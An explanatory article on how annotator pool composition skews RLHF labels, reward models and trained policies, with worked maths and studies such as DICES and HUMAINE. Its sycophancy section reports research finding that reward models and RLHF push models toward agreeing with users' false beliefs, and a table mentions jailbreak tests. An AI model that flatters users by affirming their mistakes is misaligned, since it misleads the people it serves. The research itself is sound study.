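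Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first among them in both countries.

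This matters because annotator pools are often skewed by age. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) note that crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the population, with lower incomes. Anthropic's early select group had far fewer people over 45 than its wider workforce. If preferences in such a pool vary with age as they did in HUMAINE, its labels will lean towards what younger people like.

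Older participants also declared more ties. People aged 55 and over declared ties in 39% of comparisons of how well the models had performed the task, compared with 32% for those aged 18 to 34. If both groups make the same number of comparisons and the developers drop ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, about 53% of the remaining labels come from the younger group. This small shift is even smaller for overall preference, where the tie rates were 12.5% for the older group and 9.7% for the younger group.

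A small change in preference can move a model several ranks, since many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Reward models learn from choices between responses, so a better measure is how often two groups disagree about which of a pair is better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates this for pairs of models on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and reports substantial differences between groups.

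### Safety judgments on the same conversations

PRISM and HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, so some differences between groups may come from what they talked about. DICES, the dataset of safety ratings that Pandita and colleagues used, avoids this problem because all its raters judged the same conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) chose conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, and a third of all ratings were "unsafe".

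In DICES, White raters agreed with one another more than average on some measures, and Latine raters did so on another. But each ethnic group has only 13 to 25 raters, so even with 36,400 usable ratings in the dataset, a few unusual people could shift a group's average.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses statistical models that separate the effects of raters' backgrounds from differences between conversations and between individual raters. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity had a clear effect only in combination with other factors. South Asian women, for example, were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. If a developer compared only "Asian" and "White" raters, these differences could cancel out.

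All of these studies compare people who took part. They can show that 60-year-olds on Prolific choose differently from 25-year-olds on Prolific, but not whether either group chooses like people of the same age who would never sign up.

### Why traits predict individual labels poorly

Other studies have found that knowing an annotator's background hardly helps predict their labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) describes a neural network that predicts how each annotator will label toxic content. Adding layers shared by annotators with the same background didn't significantly improve its predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group explains each member's behaviour. Raj similarly found that six background traits in PRISM were of very little use in predicting how high or low a person's ratings would be.

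Both sets of findings can be true because predicting one person's label and estimating a population's rate are different tasks. Suppose members of A choose the direct response 60% of the time and members of B 50%, which keeps the population's rate at 55%. Someone who knows nothing about an annotator should always guess "direct" and will be right 55% of the time. Someone who knows the annotator's group can do no better, because "direct" is still the best guess for A, and either guess is right half the time for B. Group membership explains only 1% of the variance in labels.

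A pool that is 80% group A will have a rate of 58%. This 3-point error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of 275 people. Individual differences mostly average out in a large pool, but a difference between groups doesn't if the pool contains the groups in the wrong proportions.

Differences between groups can also be large on a minority of items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses labels for sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographic traits and all other factors accounted for the remaining 8%. But the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator, and the odds for a Latino annotator were about half those for a White annotator.

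This difference in odds matters most for borderline tweets. If a White annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, odds 5.5 times as high mean an 85% chance for a Black annotator. If the tweet is plainly harmless and the White annotator's chance is 0.1%, the Black annotator's is only about 0.5%. The annotators' ethnicity explained little of the total variance, probably because most tweets were clear cases, but it could decide the label on a borderline tweet. Preference data may contain a larger share of borderline cases than a collection of tweets, because developers often ask people to choose between two reasonable responses to the same prompt.

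Fixed traits may also be too crude to capture the relevant differences. Arzberger and colleagues found that people considered different parts of their identity relevant from one judgment to the next. Being a parent could affect someone's view of advice about children but not their view of a political question. A single average effect for parents would hide this difference.

A pool may therefore be biased even if demographics predict its annotators' answers poorly. Poor prediction might even mean that the important differences lie in something nobody recorded. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that crowdworkers spend more time at home and alone than other people. If that affects how chatty they like a chatbot to be, a pool could match the census on age, sex and ethnicity and still prefer chattier responses than the population.

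### Tired, careless and inconsistent annotators

Meng's identity doesn't account for errors in the recorded answers. If annotators click at random or judge differently when they are tired, even a representative pool can give the wrong rate. Apparent disagreements between groups could also come from differences in how carefully people work.

If every group is equally careless, real disagreements look smaller. A false disagreement appears only if one group is more careless than another. Suppose both groups really prefer the direct response 80% of the time, but members of B click at random on half the prompts. B's measured rate drops to 65%, and the groups seem to have different tastes.

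*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives some evidence against this explanation. It reports that traits such as age, ethnicity, education and politics explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people rated. Carelessness may still have varied between groups in particular studies. In DICES, the researchers removed 6 of the 29 Black raters for poor work but none of the 22 Latine raters. The difference could easily be chance in groups this small, but the removals raised the Latine share of the pool from 18% to 21%. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

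Fatigue and stress can cause a different problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could change what annotators prefer, perhaps because the same people also review disturbing content for the same vendor. The effects of moods that vary around a person's normal preference mostly cancel out over many labels, but the effect remains if the work keeps shifting people's preferences in the same direction. Suppose rested annotators choose the direct response 55% of the time and exhausted ones 45%. If half the labels come from exhausted annotators, the overall rate is 50%, even when the annotators are a perfect random sample of the population.

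Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't yet measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot responses.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of that person's ratings in random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

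The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and checking whether most of them rated its harm above 50 out of 100. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The total, 28, is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the 18.6% figure comes from this sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels. Drawing from a random half of the raters would probably also have changed some close votes, but the researchers didn't simulate this.

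The abstract also reports that filtering moved the average rating by more than 13 points. But in the detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Even a smaller change would matter, but the labels left after filtering aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm as extremely harmful gets a lower inconsistency ratio than someone who distinguishes a request for safety information from a request for methods, so the filter could remove the second person for making a sensible distinction. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average harm rating, so the filter removes mostly permissive raters and therefore selects by preference, which causes bias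 in Meng's identity.

Repeated questions give clearer evidence of unreliability. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, ratings of paraphrased prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Both datasets used numerical scales, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge add noise to one person's ratings. Choices between two responses may therefore be more consistent.

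### Comparing the pool with a random benchmark

The most direct way to find out whether a pool is biased is to ask a random sample of the target population to judge the same items. The sample can be small. For a product whose target population is its registered users, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Choose about 50 comparisons that represent the kind of prompt in question, such as the disputed prompts in the running example.
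2. Invite users at random from the list of accounts. Aim for 400 participants, each of whom judges 10 of the comparisons, also picked at random.
3. Have the pool's annotators judge the same 50 comparisons, with the same instructions and screen layout, and put the items in a random order for everyone.
4. Weight each annotator by the share of the training labels that person supplied, so that the pool's result reflects what the reward model learned from.
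5. Subtract the benchmark's rate of choosing the direct response from the pool's rate.

The third step is necessary because most preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Fifty existing labels would leave the pool's rate uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Using the same screen also matters. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, the share of content labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across five versions of a labelling task.

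On the disputed prompts, labels from the same person have a correlation of about 0.25. The benchmark's 4,000 labels are therefore only as precise as about 1,230 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If 40 annotators each judge all 50 items and contribute equally to the training data, the margin of error for the gap is a little over 3 points. The test would easily detect the 15-point error of a pool that is 80% A, but it could miss a 2-point error. Detecting an error that small would require a much larger benchmark.

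This margin applies to the developer's existing pool. To judge whether a vendor's whole workforce is biased, the developer also has to allow for chance in which 40 people the vendor supplied. On these prompts, even 40 people drawn at random from the population would often be off by 4 points. So a 5-point gap would be a good reason to correct the current dataset, but weak evidence that the vendor's workforce is biased.

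The benchmark participants should answer the same background questions as the annotators. If members of A choose the same way in the pool as in the benchmark, and so do members of B, the gap comes from the groups' different shares in the two samples. If members of A in the pool prefer direct responses more than members of A in the benchmark do, something else about joining the pool is related to preference, and correcting the shares won't remove the whole gap.

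To check for carelessness, the developer can repeat some comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends 15 to 20 repeats to judge one annotator's consistency, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Benchmark participants complete too few comparisons for that, but one or two repeats each, in a later session, would show whether some groups are less consistent than others. The developer should calculate the gap with and without inconsistent participants, since removing them can also remove a point of view. Testing the annotators again after a break could show whether long shifts affect their choices.

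Expert labels can't replace a random benchmark when the aim is to learn what a population prefers. In DICES, the experts' label differed from the raters' majority for 34% of conversations. In most of these cases the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

The biggest weakness of the benchmark is that people can ignore the invitation. If 44% of invited users who prefer direct responses took part, but only 35% of those who prefer cautious ones, the benchmark's estimate of the share who prefer direct responses would be about 61% instead of 55%. Even random invitations don't guarantee accuracy. Eckman and colleagues show results from a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of online surveys with 20 known benchmarks, in which Pew's own randomly recruited panel had an average error of 7.8 points. The opt-in samples they list had average errors of 5.8 to 8.1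 points.

A developer can reduce this problem by paying participants properly, sending reminders, and offering a random subset of the people who haven't replied a much larger payment for a shorter task. If the people who accept the larger payment choose differently from those who replied immediately, the users who never reply may differ even more. In that case, the developer should assume that the measured gap could be off by more than its margin of error.

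## How a skew in the labels grows in the reward model and the trained policy

If a pool's annotators choose the direct response a few percentage points too often, the trained policy's error can be several times as large. The reward model roughly reproduces the pool's choice rate. Most of the growth comes when developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses.

### One reward model for people who disagree

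In the running example, group A chooses the direct response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Group B chooses it 30% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −0.85. No single gap matches both groups, so with unrestricted scores the fitted gap is the log-odds of the whole pool's choice rate.

Real reward models can't give every pair of responses its own gap. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the case where a score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For a comparison $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features, $\theta$ the weights and $\mu_z$ the share of labels that favour the first response. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

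$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)\right)\alpha_z\right] = 0.$$

The labels enter this equation only through $\mu_z$, so two datasets with the same comparisons and the same share of labels for each side produce the same reward model, whoever gave the labels. On the disputed prompts, $\mu_z$ is $0.3 + 0.5a$, where $a$ is A's share of the labels, so the fit depends directly on the make-up of the pool.

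Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the result more intuitively. Suppose developers used the fitted model to choose between pairs of responses, picking each response with its Bradley-Terry probability. On average, everyone would be exactly as well off as under a lottery that draws one annotator for each comparison and follows that person's choice. An annotator's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that comparison. In Anthropic's early dataset, where about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the labels, about four decisions in five would follow one of those 20.

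This equivalence holds only if the features capture everything people care about and the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training. It also describes only the reward model, before anyone trains a policy on it. But it shows that developers set each person's influence when they decide who enters the pool, even if they never choose weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, using 15 features to describe the responses. Some annotators did worse under the pooled fit than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true of a model that maximised the average benefit, so pooling isn't the only cause. When annotators' tastes conflict, a single model will probably disappoint some of them.

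A skew of a given size changes the scores more on a question where most people already agree. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the share of labels for one response rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which widens the score gap by 0.12. If the share rose from 0.90 to 0.93 instead, the gap would widen by 0.39, about three times as much.

Annotators who understand this arithmetic could exploit it. If A's members always chose the direct response, instead of 80% of the time, the overall rate would rise from 0.55 to 0.65. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator whose honest choices are partly random can always gain by exaggerating like this, but they don't show that anybody does. A paid worker who never uses the model has little reason to exaggerate, but an organised group of users on a public voting site might.

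### What the pooled scores leave out

A reward model can reproduce any choice rate between two responses by adjusting the gap between their scores, but with three responses it may be unable to reproduce all the choice rates, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the annotators care only about directness and the other half only about politeness, and each gives 3 points to a response with the quality they care about. Response 1 is direct and polite, response 2 is cautious and polite, and response 3 is cautious and rude.

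The pool chooses response 1 over response 2 in only 73% of comparisons because the people who care about politeness are indifferent between them. It also chooses response 2 over response 3 in only 73%, because the people who care about directness are indifferent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two reward gaps add up, so response 1 should beat response 3 in 88% of comparisons. It wins 95% because everyone prefers it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't in general follow it as a group.

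The fitted scores are then a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that they rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Their proof assumes unlimited data, unrestricted scores and a dataset that compares every pair of responses equally often. The reason is fairly simple. Setting the derivative with respect to response $i$'s score $r_i$ to zero gives

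$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The left side is the number of wins response $i$ gets if it meets each alternative once, which gives the same ranking as its Borda count. The right side is the number of wins the scores predict. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

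A response's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of people. The fitted model ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that order at 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not prevent the reversal. Their results concern direct preference optimisation, but they say that similar conclusions apply to a separate reward model.

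Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority need that information to tell whether they can afford college.

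To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of the labels come from high-income students, who choose the response that mentions the grant 35% of the time. The rest come from low-income students, who choose it 99% of the time. The pooled rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.99 = 0.478,$$

so the reward model ranks the grant response lower. Averaging the two groups' score gaps would rank it higher, since $0.8 \times (-0.62) + 0.2 \times 4.60 = 0.42$. A wider pool could also change the result. If low-income students supplied 30% of the labels, the pooled rate would be 0.54 and the ordinary reward model would put the grant response first.

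Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise the average of people's scores. This is debatable, because a large gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry model means someone chooses consistently, and people can be consistent about something trivial. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight, which hurts the low-income students here but could be a useful protection elsewhere.

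Either way, developers generally can't tell from anonymous comparisons alone which response has the highest average value, because someone who mildly prefers a response and someone who desperately needs it each contribute one label. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is true even with unlimited comparisons. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average value in some cases, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant response vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice.

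With two responses, the difference between pooling and averaging depends mainly on how widely people's own score gaps are spread. Shirali and colleagues show that pooled training finds the average gap only under the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\mathbb{E}[\Delta]),$$

where $\Delta$ is one person's gap. Expanding the left side around the average gap $m$ gives the main part of the error:

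$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

When $m$ is positive, $\sigma''(m)$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the choice rate down towards one half. In the A/B example, the average gap of 0.27 alone would give a rate of 0.567. The variance of 1.25 lowers this to about 0.546, close to the true 0.55. Estimating the variance requires knowing which labels came from the same person, which is another reason to keep annotator codes. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each label with one other label from the same annotator is enough for an approximate correction.

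They also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four answers as responses to rank. Borda count put the third answer first, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third. The average score favoured the fourth answer, "not at all likely". The comparison depends on a model that converts survey shares into scores, so it shows that the two rules can differ on real opinions but not how often they differ on chatbot responses.

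For preference labels, there is a measurement of what happens when one model learns from two conflicting sets. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which workers judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Labels used for training | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
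|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, about half each | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both tests. A different mix of labels would probably have moved it towards one of them. The conflict here came from the workers' instructions rather than their backgrounds, but the loss function uses neither, so two groups with opposed tastes should produce the same kind of compromise.

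### How training raises the odds to a power

At its exact optimum, training multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results. To see why, write the training objective for a single prompt as

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

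where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \ln Z\right].$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ turns the objective into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy.

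With two responses, $Z$ cancels when we take the ratio of their probabilities. The score gap is the log-odds of the pool's choice rate $p$, so

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{direct})}{\pi^{*}(\text{cautious})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{direct})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{cautious})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Training raises the pool's odds to the power $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5 and the base model is equally likely to give either response, the true population rate of 0.55 leads to odds of $(0.55/0.45)^5 = 2.73$, so the policy gives the direct response 73% of the time.

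The two 31-person referral pools, which differed only in the group of the first person hired, had label rates of 0.68 and 0.42. This is how often the policy gives the direct response after training on each set of labels:

| Source of labels | Label rate | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.55 | 52% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| Pool grown from an A seed | 0.68 | 59% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
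| Pool grown from a B seed | 0.42 | 46% | 42% | 17% | 0.2% |

At $\beta = 5$, a 26-point difference between the pools' label rates becomes a difference of about 80 points between the models. The model trained on the B-seeded pool gives the cautious response 83% of the time, although the population it serves mostly chooses the direct one.

Even training on labels from the whole population moves the policy from 55% to 73%, because high-reward training favours whatever the majority chose. The A-seeded pool adds another 25 points. A developer who wants the model's behaviour to reflect how people divide would therefore need to fix both the training method and the sample.

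Near an even split, each percentage point of error in the labels becomes about $\beta$ points of error in the policy. This applies to sampling error as well as bias. The rate in a random pool of 40 annotators typically differs from the population's by about 4 points on the disputed prompts. The policy produces the direct response 55% of the time if the pool's rate is 0.51, and 86% of the time if it is 0.59. About a third of such pools would have rates outside this range.

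The same growth is useful when the majority is right. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer to a factual question. With $\beta = 5$ and a base model that favors neither answer, the trained model gives the correct answer 88% of the time. Amplifying the majority is harmful mainly when the labels reflect real differences in preference, or when the pool's majority differs from the population's.

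The value $\beta = 5$ is only an illustration. The formula depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the score, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Developers also don't reach the exact optimum, because models have limited capacity and training stops at some point.

### Which behaviours training makes more common

A real model can give countless responses to a prompt, and direct ones may also be shorter, ruder or more accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how far training moves any property of the responses. Let $g(y)$ measure the property; for example, $g$ could be 1 for a direct response and 0 for any other. Under the optimal policy, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, and $Z$ is equal to $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the base model's average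 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

A property becomes more common if responses that have it tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ among the responses the base model already gives. For a yes-or-no property, the right side becomes

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the base model's shares of responses with and without the property, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ in those two sets. In the A/B example with the population's labels, setting the cautious response's score to 0 gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (2.73 - 1)/1.86 = 0.23$, which is the rise from 50% to 73%.

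When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$, so its direction depends only on whether direct responses score higher on average than cautious ones. Comparing the two averages is a convenient check, but it can fail in two ways.

Weak optimisation makes a property more common if responses with it have a higher average score, which can't be judged by counting wins. Suppose 90% of direct responses each beat a cautious response 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blunt that they win only 1% of the time. Direct responses win 54% of comparisons, but their average score, measured as the log-odds of beating the cautious response, is $0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) = -0.09$. This is below the cautious response's score of 0, so weak optimisation makes directness less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if responses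 with the property win almost every time, as long as the rare losses are large enough.

Strong optimisation can move the policy in the opposite direction from weak optimisation. Suppose every direct response scores 1, while 99% of cautious responses score 0 and the other 1% score 2. If the base model splits evenly between direct and cautious responses, training at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of direct responses to 72%. At $\beta = 5$ the share falls to 40%, because stronger optimisation heavily favours the few cautious responses that score 2. The effect of a skewed pool on the trained model can therefore depend on how the annotators scored a few unusual responses.

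Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by sampling $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-$N$, Shapira and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,U^{N-1}),$$

where $U(y)$ is the probability that another response from the base model scores no higher than $y$. A sampled response wins if the other $N-1$ all score no higher, which has probability $U^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ samples could be the winner.

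Best-of-$N$ uses only the order of the scores. In the simplest version of the A/B example, all direct responses share one score and all cautious responses share another. With the population's labels, direct responses score higher, so best-of-four selects one unless all four samples are cautious. It therefore selects a direct response 94% of the time. The A-seeded pool gives the same rate because it exaggerates the gap between the scores without changing their order. The B-seeded pool reverses the order, which lowers the rate to 6%. In practice, responses of each kind vary in score, so the change would be less abrupt.

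### An experiment on agreement with users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their prompts combine factual questions with pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In others, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

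For each prompt, a model generated 128 responses, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to correct it. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the result probably isn't peculiar to one of them.

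They next checked whether the sign of this score gap predicted how behaviour would change, by applying best-of-$N$ to a different language model with the same reward scores. A larger $N$ made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on prompts where correction did. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

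These results support the theory's prediction about direction but don't test its prediction about size. The measured gaps could also partly reflect a preference for warmer or more confident writing, which instructions to support the user may produce. Shapira and colleagues didn't explicitly control for differences in length or emotional tone.

The experiment examined agreement bias, and nobody compared reward models trained on different groups of annotators. The covariance formula applies to any measurable property, so the same mechanism should amplify a group's preference for direct answers once the reward model's scores reflect it. This prediction is an inference from the mathematics, and testing it would require training policies on labels from pools with known differences.

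Recruitment could still affect sycophancy itself. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models favour agreement more when the people who write the prompts also label the responses. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may prefer a response that agrees, whereas a separate annotator may not share the mistake. If they are right, replacing paid annotators with users who rate their own conversations would change the scores, even if both groups came from the same population.

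### When training doesn't enlarge the skew

With weak optimisation, the policy stays close to the base model. In the A/B table, all three policies at $\beta = 0.5$ are nearer to an even split than the labels are. But the policy also learns less of what annotators agree on, such as a preference for accurate or readable answers.

Training also has little effect if the base model is already nearly certain, because the product $p_1 p_0$ is close to zero. Suppose the base model gives the direct response 99% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, the B-seeded pool lowers this only to about 95% and the A-seeded pool raises it to nearly 100%, so the choice of seed changes this rate by less than 5 percentage points. But the model then gives direct responses almost regardless of what the annotators prefer, so its bias comes from the base model instead of the pool.

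*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, a 51% majority is enough to cause it, since the best policy always gives the response with the highest score. Collapse can also happen with the penalty, because a response that the base model never gives stays at zero probability however many annotators prefer it.

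Near-certain base models may be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the base model usually gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's choice rates were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra word multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. But these figures are for particular wordings. A model could give one wording much more probability than another and still divide evenly between direct and cautious answers once all the wordings of each are added together.

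In the two-response formula, the policy is guaranteed to reproduce the pool's choice rates only if $\beta = 1$ and the base model splits evenly. Xiao and colleagues designed a method that removes the second condition. Instead of penalising distance from the base model, it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\right],$$

which rewards variety in the responses. By the same argument as before, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The ratio between two responses' probabilities then equals the odds implied by their scores, so a pool that divides 55 to 45 produces a policy that does too.

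The first version worked badly on real text. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model hadn't learned to score nonsense reliably. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the method produced text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity measures how improbable each word is on average, and lower values usually mean more natural writing.

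Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the matching to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model. This produced readable text and reduced the divergence between the policy's choice rates and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. The match was still far from exact, and both models are small and old by current standards.

Even exact matching reproduces the preferences of the annotator pool rather than those of the population. A policy trained on the A-seeded pool's labels would give the direct response 68% of the time, and one trained on the B-seeded pool's labels would give it 42% of the time. Matching would also reproduce annotators' errors. If annotators pick the right answer to a factual question 60% of the time, the policy would be wrong 40% of the time, so matching suits questions of taste much better than questions of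 fact.

For a property that developers can detect automatically, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that has it. The smallest penalty that stops the property becoming more common is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the A/B example with the A-seeded pool, the penalty equals the score gap of about 0.75 and returns the policy to the base model's even split. With the B-seeded pool, directness becomes less common, so the penalty is zero and the policy still drops to 17%. Preventing that drop would require a second penalty, on cautious responses. Using both penalties keeps the policy at the base model's 50%, which is close to the population's 55% only because the base model in this example is evenly split.

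## Testing a trained reward model for the preferences of its annotators

Anyone who can run a trained reward model can compare its scores with people's choices. How much this reveals about the annotators depends on whose choices are used. The most informative test is to train a second model on a different pool of annotators, and the least informative is to compare the original model's scores with choices made by the annotators' own colleagues.

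### Holding out whole annotators

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they set aside before training. If they pick these labels at random, most annotators have labels in both the training set and the test set, so a model that has learned one annotator's habits scores higher on the test because of them. Developers can prevent this by setting aside all the labels from some annotators and testing only on those.

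Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured the effect in three datasets of crowdworkers' writing. They trained the 2018 language model BERT and compared its accuracy on writers absent from its training data with its accuracy on random test sets of the same size. In OpenBookQA, which contains science questions written by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of unseen writers. In the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for about half the groups.

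To test whether the unseen writers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's questions from the test set into training, keeping the training set the same size. In OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the questions weren't inherently difficult. In the third dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy hardly changed.

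Annotators who only choose between responses leave fewer traces in the text than people who write it. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the prompts for their comparisons, and users who rate their own conversations write theirs too. A reward model trained on such data could learn to associate a certain style of prompt with a certain taste in answers.

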